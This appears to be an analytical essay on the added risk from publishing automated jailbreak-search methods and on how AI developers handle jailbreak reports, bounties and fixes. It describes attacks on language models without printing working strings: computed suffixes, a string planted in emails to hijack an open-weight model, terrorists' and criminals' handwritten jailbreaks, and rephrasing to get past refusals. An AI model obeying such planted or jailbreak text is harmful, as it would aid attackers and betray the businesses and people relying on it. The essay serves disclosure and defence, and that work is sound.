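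Someone who is content with an open model therefore has little need for a suffix. A new search method adds risk mainly when its suffixes transfer to closed models, and only for tasks where the closed model is clearly better than the best open one. The gap between open and closed models varies by task. According to CBS News, Moonshot says that Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but that it did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. For a task like that, an attacker gains very little by using a suffix to get past Claude's refusals.

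Attackers also have other ways to get around safety training on closed models. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 by combining simple public techniques, so an attacker doesn't need to compute a suffix to get help from Grok. Some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models, and Kapoor and colleagues note that this can also weaken safety training. A new search method would help attackers most on the models that best resist handwritten prompts, but nobody has published good evidence on how often computed suffixes transfer to those models.

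An important exception is an attack on someone else's copy of an open-weight model. Suppose a business uses such a model to read its customers' emails. An attacker can't alter the business's copy, and removing refusals from his own wouldn't affect it. But he can download an identical copy, use it to compute a string that makes the model follow his instructions, and email that string to the business. The string doesn't have to transfer to a different model. His main alternative is to write the email's instructions by hand, so a better search method could add real risk here.

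### Known cases of misuse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and Russian cybercriminals have reportedly used jailbreaks. The claim about Boko Haram comes from a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Some of them described training sessions that foreign operatives ran in person between 2023 and 2025. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session, and that trainers showed commanders how to write prompts and jailbreaks.

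Those jailbreaks seem to have been handwritten. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* describes them as ways of phrasing a question. *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026) reports that the fighters often disguised their requests as legitimate projects, and Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that they used multiple accounts. None of these articles mentions a computed suffix.

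Some of the help was probably available to anyone without a jailbreak. A former commander told Juelich that after a trench stopped an assault on a military base, the group asked AI tools how to make motorcycles jump over such obstacles. Other former members said that AI had helped them build more powerful bombs, which is the kind of help that safety tuning is meant to prevent.

Parts of this testimony from former members of the group sound exaggerated. One told Juelich that they had received an answer on everything. It's also unclear how much of the testimony concerns recent safeguards. Modern Ghana puts the latest interviews in mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) says the interviews took place in 2025 and 2026. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that AI was mostly a "force multiplier" for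 such groups and less likely to lead to new types of attack.

The claim about Russian cybercriminals probably refers to research by the security company Cato Networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, someone calling himself Trim posted a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude to a Russian-language forum in March 2026. By June he was selling a hacking tool built around those jailbreaks, which were also handwritten. When Claude still refused, he recommended switching to other models, including open-weight ones. He said he had paid $4 for grey-market access to Claude, so losing an account would have cost him very little.

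Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the hacking cases, suspected state-backed groups, criminals and a lone political activist used Claude to find targets, write malicious software and steal data. Several used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. In a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, Claude objected to the political bias in a system for scoring journalists, but the operator relabelled the bias in neutral terms and carried on.

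Neither Anthropic's hacking cases nor the accounts of Juelich's study and of Trim describe anyone using a computed suffix. This is weak evidence that criminals don't use them. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and it writes more about what the hackers did with Claude than about how they got past its refusals. Other companies and governments may have seen cases that Anthropic didn't. Such reports also can't show how many people misused a downloaded model instead, because that usually leaves no record with the model's developer.

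Companies could provide better evidence from their own logs. GCG's suffixes look so unlike ordinary writing that a company could search for similar strings in messages from banned accounts and publish the count. This search would miss suffixes designed to be readable, but a count near zero would still suggest that few criminals have copied the 2023 method.

### What many published methods add together

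Authors of attack papers often say that one more method makes no difference. The best evidence on this comes from *Claudini*, which first appeared in March 2026 and has since been revised. Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't the only agent that did much better with the library of 33 published methods than with GCG alone. The table gives the best loss that it and GPT-5.5 reached during development on the random-token task:

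| Agent | Starting from GCG alone | Starting from all 33 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

These differences are large, since cutting the loss by 2 makes the target text at least seven times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4). The strongest published method reached a loss of 3.78 with its original settings and 1.70 after automated tuning. Starting from GCG alone, Claude Opus 4.6 got below 3.78, while GPT-5.5 reached neither figure. The library therefore helped both agents a lot, but a capable agent could make considerable progress without it.

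The 33rd author could have truthfully said that her paper hardly changed what an attacker could do, and so could most of the earlier authors. Yet together their methods gave the agents a large advantage. Judging each paper's marginal risk separately can miss this combined effect.

However, the team compared a library of one method with a library of 33, which doesn't show how much a 34th would add. Claude's best algorithm combined ideas from only a few of the methods, so many of the others may have contributed nothing. To measure what one paper adds, researchers could run the agents with the full library and then without that paper's method, repeating each test many times because luck affects how well an agent does.

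It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from the papers being public, since the agents that started from GCG could have searched online for the other methods. Nobody told them to, and GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. The library gave agents working code and results for every method, so someone who collects and implements scattered methods may add more risk than someone who publishes a typical paper.

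A lower loss on random tokens doesn't show how much harm an attacker could do. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model trained to resist planted instructions, the best of the agents' methods forced a chosen harmless word in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. This test resembles the attack on a business that uses an open-weight model to read its emails. The team didn't report tests on closed commercial models. A high success rate on the source model may be a very poor guide to success on those models, as it was for Du and colleagues' Vicuna suffixes.

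*Claudini* sees limited potential for serious misuse because the methods require gradients and don't make jailbreaks dramatically stronger. It also argues that keeping vulnerabilities quiet "only helps the attackers who would find them anyway". The paper's own results weaken this argument, because if agents with fewer published methods do much worse, some attackers who use such agents would too.

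Their better argument is that any new defence should at least be tested against agents like theirs. The library helps attackers, but it also has a clear benefit here, because an agent that starts with only GCG would probably be a weaker opponent and make a poor defence look good.

### What a harmful answer enables

A successful jailbreak gives the attacker only text, unless the model can also take actions. To do physical harm, the attacker still has to understand the text, notice any mistakes in it and carry out the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help novices do such work in biology.

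Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that modelled steps in making a virus. The researchers who assessed the results didn't know who was in which group.

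Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

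Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish them.

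These figures can be applied to the earlier example, in which a new search method gave help to 30 more people. Suppose 5% of them would have succeeded at some dangerous task anyway, and help from a model raises this to 7%. The method then adds 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 successes on average, with a range from preventing about 0.4 to adding about 2.4. An extra 0.6 successes would hardly matter if the task were a petty fraud, but would matter a great deal if it were making a virus that could start a pandemic.

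In one respect, the trial probably overstates the help a suffix would provide. Its participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day with no safety classifier to block them, while someone relying on a suffix that worked one time in seven would get much less help. The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks. Someone working in secret would have to find their own equipment and materials.

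In other respects, the study may understate the danger. The newest models that participants used were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the companies have since released much more capable ones. Many participants didn't make full use of the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. It also provides little evidence about experts, who can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions.

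The trial also doesn't show much about hacking, where a model can do the work itself. Anthropic describes a single activist who used Claude, through stolen keys, against 42 organizations and got into the internal systems of at least 14. He needed no manual skill or laboratory. If a suffix got such a person past a stronger model's refusals, the model could carry out a break-in instead of just giving instructions.

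### What the estimate depends on

The risk that a new search method adds depends heavily on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If open models caught up completely, an attacker would have almost no reason to compute a suffix for a closed chatbot, and suffixes would mainly be useful for planted instructions. If governments restricted the release of capable open models, the gap would probably widen. Suffixes that transferred to closed models would then be more valuable to attackers, even as total misuse fell.

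How much a published method adds to the risk also depends on how companies respond. A company that runs a closed model can change its filters after publication, which limits how long the method adds much risk. A business that uses a downloaded model has to install a new version or a filter itself, and may never hear about the attack.

Automated search could also become more attractive to attackers relative to handwritten jailbreaks. As companies get better at blocking handwritten prompts, attackers have more reason to try an automated search, and coding agents reduce the skill they need to run one. The lack of known criminal cases so far is therefore better evidence about the methods published in 2023 than about those coding agents are producing in 2026.

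## Whether a reported flaw gets received and fixed

A private report protects people only if somebody at the company reads it and can act on it. In 2026, whether that happens depends on the company and the kind of harm. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks but mostly require the finder to stay silent about them. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Outsiders have almost no figures on how long any of these companies take to fix reported flaws.

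### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

Reports about biology pay the most. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without setting off its moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) places every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Researchers still have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

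Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's Constitutional Classifiers and draws detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic grades the answers by an internal rubric at its own discretion. Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

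A researcher who invents a better search method and wins a bounty with it may have signed away the right to describe the method. Her promise to keep her "findings" private may cover only the winning string, or it may also cover the program that computed it. A cautious researcher would probably ask a lawyer, or publish first and give up the bounty.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Secrecy is easy to defend before a flaw is fixed. After a fix, the best defence is that many fixes are narrow, so a description of the old jailbreak might lead somebody to a new one, but a company that gives this reason is admitting that it hasn't fixed very much.

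A researcher bound by such an agreement may not be free to warn a second company, but the companies can warn each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have agreed to share this kind of information. A report to one could reach the others, but the public can't see how often that happens.

People who don't join the private programmes have fewer options. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March excludes jailbreaks, but it accepts text that an attacker plants to hijack another person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. The same adversarial string could therefore qualify when it is hidden in a web page that someone's agent reads, but not when a user pastes it into their own chat. The distinction makes some sense, because planted text has an obvious victim.

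The 50% threshold makes reports easier for staff to confirm, but it is poorly suited to judging automated attacks. A string that hijacks one agent in seven would fall well short of the threshold, yet an attacker who emailed it to the owners of 700 agents could expect about 100 successes.

Anthropic's public security bounty policy, dated May 2026, also excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different address. So Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the private programmes has nowhere safe to report a biology jailbreak directly. She can email Anthropic, but she can't be sure of a reply, because Anthropic's promise to acknowledge submissions within three working days is part of a programme that excludes jailbreaks.

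Anthropic's most open reporting channel, started at the end of June 2026, is for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

| Channel | Who can use it | Reward | Non-disclosure agreement |
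|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks by email | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats the two subjects differently because of outside pressure. The timing fits, since the cyber programme followed a public row with the US government and nothing comparable has happened over biology. A more charitable explanation is that security researchers expect to publish and would have ignored a programme that barred them from doing so. Leaked biology answers could also do harm that no patch could undo. That would justify keeping the answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't say in general terms that she found a jailbreak and that Anthropic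 fixed it.

### Why Google leaves jailbreaks out

Google launched a dedicated bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that the program excludes jailbreaks, though Google encourages people to report them by other means. Google said it excluded them because fixing them takes long-term work.

Google had explained this more fully about a year earlier, in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the user who typed it, so its impact is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it's hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same bug. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, in which case Google could never block them all.

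The argument about sessions is the weakest, because the potential victims of a jailbreak that explains how to make a chemical weapon aren't in the chat. Duplicates are a serious problem for computed suffixes, because anyone with a copy of GCG can generate a thousand different strings that exploit one weakness, and paying for each would be too expensive. A company could instead pay for each new method. OpenAI offered its April prize only for the first universal jailbreak, and Anthropic pays only for novel ones. Both rules limit duplicates, but each company still has to judge what counts as new.

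Google also said that reports are hard to confirm because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If its staff can't reproduce the behaviour, they can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour appears only once in a hundred attempts. A suffix that works 2% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of failing on all of 50 attempts, so a careful tester could easily reject a true report. The model may also have changed since the researcher tested it.

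Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. This also answers the worry about an infinite supply, as long as new jailbreaks resemble the old ones. Even if Google is right that a full fix takes years, it could still accept reports. A company can't plan long-term work well without knowing which techniques succeed, and it might want to warn customers or add a temporary filter in the meantime.

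Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools in Google's product and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. The button gave no acknowledgement, and the form carried a warning that Google might not act. Both are for complaints about a particular reply, so a researcher has no way to describe a method there that works on thousands of requests.

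Google's publication rules are more generous than those of either private biology programme. For the flaws it accepts, it asks for reasonable notice and then lets the finder publish, a policy it sums up as "we buy bugs, not silence". But it doesn't want reports of jailbreaks, and a company that pays for one may permanently bar the researcher from publishing it.

### The report to xAI

SpaceXAI's bounty programme excludes problems with its models and directs people to an email address. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Rich Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

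This is his own account, and a company can fix a flaw without thanking the person who reported it. But he couldn't tell whether anyone had read his email, so he couldn't sensibly decide when it was safe to publish. The weaknesses that FAR.AI later found in Grok 4.5 aren't encouraging, but its tests used other people's techniques, so they don't show whether xAI fixed his jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may keep companies quiet. If a developer replies to confirm that its chatbot explained how to build a weapon, and somebody later uses such instructions, the victims could use the reply to help show that the developer knew. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that liability could discourage developers from recording their models' risks. There's no direct evidence that this explains xAI's silence, and having too few staff to answer reports would have the same effect.

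Having contacts doesn't fully solve the problem either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable and don't guarantee they will act.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most public jailbreak report of 2026 concerned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and didn't involve computed suffixes. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of it with fewer safeguards for selected organizations working on cyber defence. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. When Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and take the model offline, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign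 nationals from using it, even those living in the United States.

The order took effect on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about what had been found. Anthropic at first described a possible narrow jailbreak for which it had only "verbal evidence". The administration pointed to a report from a trusted partner.

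Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris to examine the flaw. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems, using open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

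The researchers had typed a request that programmers make every day, not a computed suffix, and Moussouris didn't think it should count as a bypass. The case is therefore no evidence of how well Fable 5 resists a suffix search, but it does show how a company and a government reacted to a report when they had no agreed way to judge its severity.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. But in Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models.

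Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Moussouris wrote in June that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the researchers' paper, which Anthropic had given her. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts had signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable", but Moussouris said her colleagues hadn't seen the paper. They objected to the export controls regardless of what the paper contained. Senator Mark Warner also doubted the government's motives, citing what he called its hostility toward Anthropic.

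The controls lasted less than three weeks. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had lifted them late on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests to Fable 5 now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

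Anthropic conceded that the fix, a classifier, stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned in June that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argued that the fix had made it worse for them. She also pointed out that attackers could carry on with other models.

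Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the government's order, which is some evidence against Google's view that such fixes need long-term work. However, few reports come with an order that forces the company to withdraw its main product, so 18 days is a poor guide to what an ordinary researcher can expect. The 99% figure also covers only the reported technique. And Anthropic was willing to refuse many more legitimate requests, which another company might be unwilling to do for a flaw this small.

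### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The early version that Anthropic has published runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level should be several times more serious than the one below it. The level comes from adding up scores on four questions:

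- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools that already exist?
- How many different targets or types of attack does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits something the developer can't fix soon.

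Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would score zero because attackers have other ways to do so.

This rule applies the idea of marginal risk, so a jailbreak can become less severe without anybody fixing it. If an open-weight model catches up with Fable 5 at hacking, every hacking jailbreak for Fable 5 becomes less serious on this scale.

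By the same rule, the Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right, since many other models could do the same work. Anthropic drafted the rule just after arguing that the finding was minor, so it had an interest in the outcome. But it drafted the rule with partners including Amazon, whose researchers had reported the problem. The rule itself also seems reasonable, because a severity scale that ignored what attackers could already do would produce a lot of false alarms.

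A computed suffix would be awkward to score. Suppose a trusted researcher finds a string that gets Fable 5 to write new attack software for many kinds of target. It would score high on the first two questions. It would also be easy to use, since an attacker only has to paste it. Its availability score depends on whether reviewers score the string or the search that produced it. If the researcher has kept the string confidential, it gets zero for availability. But if she found it with a public program that anyone can run overnight, that zero would be misleading, because attackers could soon have strings just as good.

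Publishing a technique raises its score, because public techniques get full marks for availability. A researcher whose private report has led to no action could therefore make her finding officially more serious by posting it online. Companies that tie their response times to the scale will have to avoid rewarding this, for instance by setting firm deadlines for confidential reports.

CNAS wants the government to run the process instead. It proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency collect jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and judge how serious they are. Its criteria are close to Anthropic's, but it adds whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a multi-step agent task. This is useful because a suffix that gets one reply may not keep an agent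 working on an attack for hours.

A government process would remove the companies' power to evaluate themselves. It would also give officials some control over what researchers publish, because CNAS wants the same process to authorize public disclosure. Researchers who worry that a company will stay silent about a flaw might worry almost as much that a security agency will.

### Correcting a model that people have downloaded

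Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every user in one day and bring it back with a new classifier. Nobody could have done that to Kimi K2.7, an earlier model in Moonshot's open-weight Kimi series, although Anthropic's tests suggested that model could do the same work. Moussouris similarly pointed out that the export controls couldn't reach foreign and open-weight models.

A developer corrects an open-weight model by publishing a new file of weights. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the old model to read customers' emails, and a researcher finds a string that makes it forward the emails to a stranger. Perhaps 300 of the businesses rent the model from a hosting company, which can replace it for all of them. Another 400 run an unmodified copy on their own computers and have to install the new file themselves. The last 300 have trained their copies further on their own documents. Swapping the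 file would discard that training, so they have to repeat it on the corrected model and check that everything still works.

Suppose 1,000 businesses use a flawed open-weight model. Of these, 300 use it through hosting companies, 400 run their own unmodified copies, and 300 run customized ones. If every hosting company applies a fix, along with half of the businesses with unmodified copies and a fifth of those with customized ones, then 300 + 200 + 60 = 560 businesses are safe from the flaw. The other 440 still have it, possibly for years. The numbers are invented, but some businesses will always be slow to apply a fix, and an attacker can keep trying until he finds one.

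A business can also protect itself without new weights by filtering incoming messages or by not letting the model send email on its own. It can do this only if it knows about the flaw, but no list exists of everyone who runs a given model. The researcher can notify the developer, the big hosting companies and the sites that distribute weights. Everyone else must learn of it from a public notice, which attackers can also read.

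For ordinary software, many companies use scanners that compare the programs they run with public lists of vulnerable versions and raise an alarm if they find a match. This would also work for exact copies of a model's weights, but it wouldn't work well for customized copies, whose weights have all changed a little. An adversarial suffix may or may not still work on a customized copy, and the only way to find out is to test it.

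These difficulties matter mainly for attacks on somebody else's copy, since people can remove the refusals from their own. The businesses that run open-weight models are therefore the ones to warn. They need to know which versions are vulnerable and what to turn off, but they rarely need the string itself. A developer can supply a test that exploits the weakness only to make the model do something harmless.

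### What researchers do with their findings

Companies can't respond to reports that researchers never send. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, a 2025 survey by Lent, Galinkin and colleagues in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology for signs that the researchers had followed the customs of computer security. The papers dated from 2019 to 2024 and covered both attacks and defences.

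None of the 80 papers mentioned coordinated disclosure. Forty-one didn't discuss ethics at all, and only 37% mentioned that the work might be misused. Lent and colleagues found no usable code for 36% of the papers, because it hadn't been released, the link was broken or the online folder was empty. They criticize this because defenders then have to rebuild an attack before they can test against it.

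Roughly 50 of the papers had therefore released code without any mention of warning a developer first. This was probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the work used older downloadable models such as Google's BERT, which produce labels or predictions rather than conversation, and some used small models that the authors had trained themselves. There may be no one to warn about such models. Lent and colleagues argue that Google and Meta still distribute official versions of the popular ones, so the authors could at least have told those companies. Lent and colleagues also found no clear statement about disclosure in the papers that used newer commercial models.

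The survey misses authors who contacted a company but didn't mention it in their paper. It also leaves out papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, including the 2023 GCG paper, whose authors did warn the companies, and probably many other jailbreak papers. The figure of zero is good evidence that disclosure hadn't become customary in this research community by 2024, but weaker evidence about the people who attack commercial chatbots today.

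### Legal risk

A researcher can usually compute a suffix on a downloaded model without breaking any rules. The legal risk starts when she tries it on ChatGPT or Claude, where asking for harmful answers generally violates the terms of use.

Researchers in the United States have also worried about copyright law, which forbids getting around technical locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. In 2024 some of them asked the US Copyright Office to support an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems. The Office declined that October, concluding that the obstacles they described came mainly from the platforms' control over their own services and that an exemption wouldn't remove them. The decision suggests that typing a strange string into a chatbot may not break the law on locks, but someone testing suffixes still depends on the company's goodwill.

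Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who report flaws in good faith. Anthropic makes this promise in its disclosure policy and its public security bounty, but only for research that follows the policy, and both policies exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this leaves researchers unsure whether they have any protection. Anthropic invites people to email their jailbreaks, so suing one of them would look very bad. But Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith, and the promise covers only legal action, so it could still close the person's account.

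Google's rules on prohibited uses of its AI make an exception for scientific and educational work, among other things. Google explained in its bounty post that this allows security researchers to report problems through the feedback buttons. The exception is useful, but the buttons are too crude for reporting a new attack method.

The private bounties solve the legal problem for researchers who are admitted. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers for authorized testing. In effect, researchers get permission to attack the model in return for their silence. A company could give permission without requiring silence by publicly promising not to sue or ban anyone who tests for jailbreaks, reports them promptly and keeps harmful answers private.

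### FLARE-AI and a shared front door

In July 2026 Longpre and colleagues, from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting flaws. It passes reports on to the CERT Coordination Center.

This could have helped in the xAI case. The centre would have had its own dated record of the report, so the company couldn't later claim it had never heard of the problem. The centre could also have warned any other developer whose model had the same weakness. But it can't make a company answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the project is at an early stage and relies on developers choosing to take part, and the companies with the worst record of answering emailed reports may be the last to join.

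FLARE-AI also can't fully solve the problem of downloaded models. It can send Moonshot a report and could help publish a notice for Moonshot's users, but it can't identify those users any better than Moonshot can.

### What figures on repair times would settle

There is little public data on repairs. In the first year of its bounty for generative AI, Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. The programme excluded jailbreaks, and Google didn't say how long the changes took. Anthropic's 18 days with Fable 5 is a single case under extraordinary pressure.

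Better figures would include the date of each report, when the company replied, when it made a change, and how well the attack worked before and after. For a suffix, the attack's success has to be measured with newly computed strings. The company should also count how many harmless requests its model now refuses.

Suppose two companies each received 20 reports of computed suffixes in a year, and published these results:

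| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports it acted on within 90 days | 18 | 6 |
| Average time taken for those reports | 30 days | 10 days |
| Success rate of new strings, before and after | 30%, then 5% | 30%, then 27% |
| Harmless requests refused, before and after | 1%, then 2% | 1%, then 1% |

Company B ignored 14 of the 20 reports, and its changes barely affected new strings, but it would look three times as fast as Company A if it announced only its average time. A fair comparison has to include the reports that are still open.

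If most companies turned out to be like A, a researcher would have good reason to wait a month or two before publishing. She would have much less reason to wait for a company like B, whose customers would be better off knowing about the weakness. It would also help to know whether companies like B work faster as a publication date approaches. If they do, a firm deadline is their main reason to hurry, and agreements that forbid publication forever remove it.

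Repair times wouldn't settle every question about the search methods, because a company might handle every report quickly and still face a new method every month. The success rate of new strings would then return to its old level after each repair, and the same records would show this if the company kept them for several years. For open-weight models, the developer would also need to estimate how many copies in use have the correction. Hosting companies could report this for the copies they run, and distribution sites could compare downloads of the old and new versions, but copies on private computers would remain uncounted.
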